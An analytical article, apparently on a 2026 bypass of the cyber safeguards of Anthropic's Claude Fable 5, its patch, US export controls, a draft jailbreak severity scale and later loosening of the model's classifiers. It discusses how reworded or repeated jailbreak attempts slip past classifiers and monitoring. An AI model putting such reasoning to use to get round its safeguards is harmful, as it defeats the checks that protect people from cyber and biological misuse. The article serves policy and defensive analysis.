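If exactly 1 per cent of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. This matters only if the answers that get through are useful, and the many blocked attempts might alert Anthropic's monitoring. The 99 per cent figure applies only to this one technique, and Anthropic gives no figure for reworded versions of it. In 2023, reworded jailbreaks often got past OpenAI's defences.

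Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* says that the patch left the model's abilities unchanged, and that a filter for one known technique does not stop undiscovered ones. The second criticism is fair for unrelated methods but probably a little too strong for close variants of a known attack, because in experiments with rapid response, a classifier could learn to block such variants from one example.

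The repair took less than three weeks, so a developer can block a known technique in that time. It is a poor guide to how long repairs usually take, because Anthropic had its best model offline and the government was waiting for a solution. Even if every repair were equally urgent, one success in one attempt would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This case cannot be used to estimate the rate for techniques that nobody has reported, because Anthropic could not count them.

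The incident also doesn't show how long the bypass would have kept working, because Anthropic withdrew the model a day after Amazon's call. Nobody could use the method on the public service while the company worked on the patch.

Anthropic says the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it has not said how many more. If the classifier wrongly flagged one extra coding request in 500, a programmer who made 200 requests a day would lose Fable 5's answer about twice in a working week. Opus 4.8 would answer those requests instead.

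The patch seems to have done little to keep this particular information from attackers, because blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, which could also find the same flaws. The patch would be more useful if the technique could also have exposed flaws that only Fable 5 can find. The extra false positives are harder to justify on security grounds the less dangerous the bypass was.

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the original and the repaired safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its methods, testing hours or results, so this is Anthropic's account of a government finding. If that account is accurate, experts within the department that had restricted the model thought highly of its original safeguards. The two positions need not conflict, because safeguards can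 be strong overall and still miss one technique.

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again when he lifted the controls. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for current and future models and to tell it about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. The government obtained these commitments as well as the patch, so lifting the controls doesn't clearly show that it thought the patch alone was enough.

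### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that the dispute had been harder to settle because developers and governments had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It has been drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has five levels. CJS-0 is for purely informational findings, CJS-1 to CJS-3 cover low, medium and high severity, and CJS-4 is for critical jailbreaks. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

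The level depends on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level help with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One software flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns it into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
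| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain it | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

An assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the assessor may raise the provisional level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but may not lower it.

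Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have given an attacker something new and valuable, so it would have scored above zero for capability gain. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that got a current model to find it would score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0.

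By the same reasoning, the Amazon bypass would get CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could match all of its results. The draft therefore supports the position Anthropic had already taken in the dispute. This may be reasonable, because help that attackers can easily get elsewhere adds little risk. But much then depends on the score for capability gain, which the developer may be the first to assign. The rule against lowering a provisional level doesn't protect against a developer setting that score too low at the start.

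Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools has another drawback. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* invites a comparison with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. That system's base score depends on the flaw itself and stays the same over time. A jailbreak's CJS level, however, can fall without any repair if a rival releases a capable model with weak safeguards. Each developer could then correctly say that a jailbreak of its own model added little, while the total help available to attackers kept growing. Isaac Harris, who runs the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute, raised a related problem with iTnews, asking how the US government would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards.

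Adding the scores can also hide differences. A well-known, easy-to-use trick that adds little capability could get the same total as a powerful method that only one team knows. An automated attack like AISI's would be hard to score, because it took months of specialist work to invent, but if the program leaked, using it would require much less skill and its discoverability score could quickly go from zero to the maximum.

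On this scale, universality mainly affects breadth, which is only one of the four criteria. A universal jailbreak of a model like Mythos 5 would usually also score highly for capability gain, but a universal jailbreak of a weak model might be rated CJS-0. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and that it is setting up a team to monitor its reporting channels around the clock.

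### Fable 5 since its return

No outside tester appears to have publicly confirmed a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, by early October 2026. FAR.AI found none when it tested fixed combinations in July, after the repair. Anthropic opened its reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks around the time the model returned, but it does not appear to have published the submissions. Someone could therefore have found a universal jailbreak without outsiders knowing.

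Anthropic has since relaxed some of the safeguards. When it launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions because its tests suggested that the model could seriously help someone develop a biological weapon. FAR.AI's biology result therefore dates from when the classifier blocked nearly everything in the subject, which is much easier than telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

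On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had retrained its biology classifier. It had worked with experts inside and outside the company to rewrite the constitution, the list of permitted and forbidden content, so that it described harmless uses in more detail. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier sent about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 can now help with more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and clinical work. It still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, so professional researchers cannot use it for much of their work.

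A smaller margin gives a jailbreak less distance to cover, but the new classifier may also recognise dangerous requests more accurately. Sharma and colleagues found in 2025 that examples of permitted content made their classifiers more robust. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for how well it resists jailbreaks.

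Anthropic has also changed its rules for cyber requests. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, it reports 60 per cent fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of this drop comes from the new rules, which let users ask Fable 5.1 to find software flaws. The newer model therefore allows some of what Amazon's researchers needed a bypass to get in June. It still may not develop exploits for the flaws it finds.
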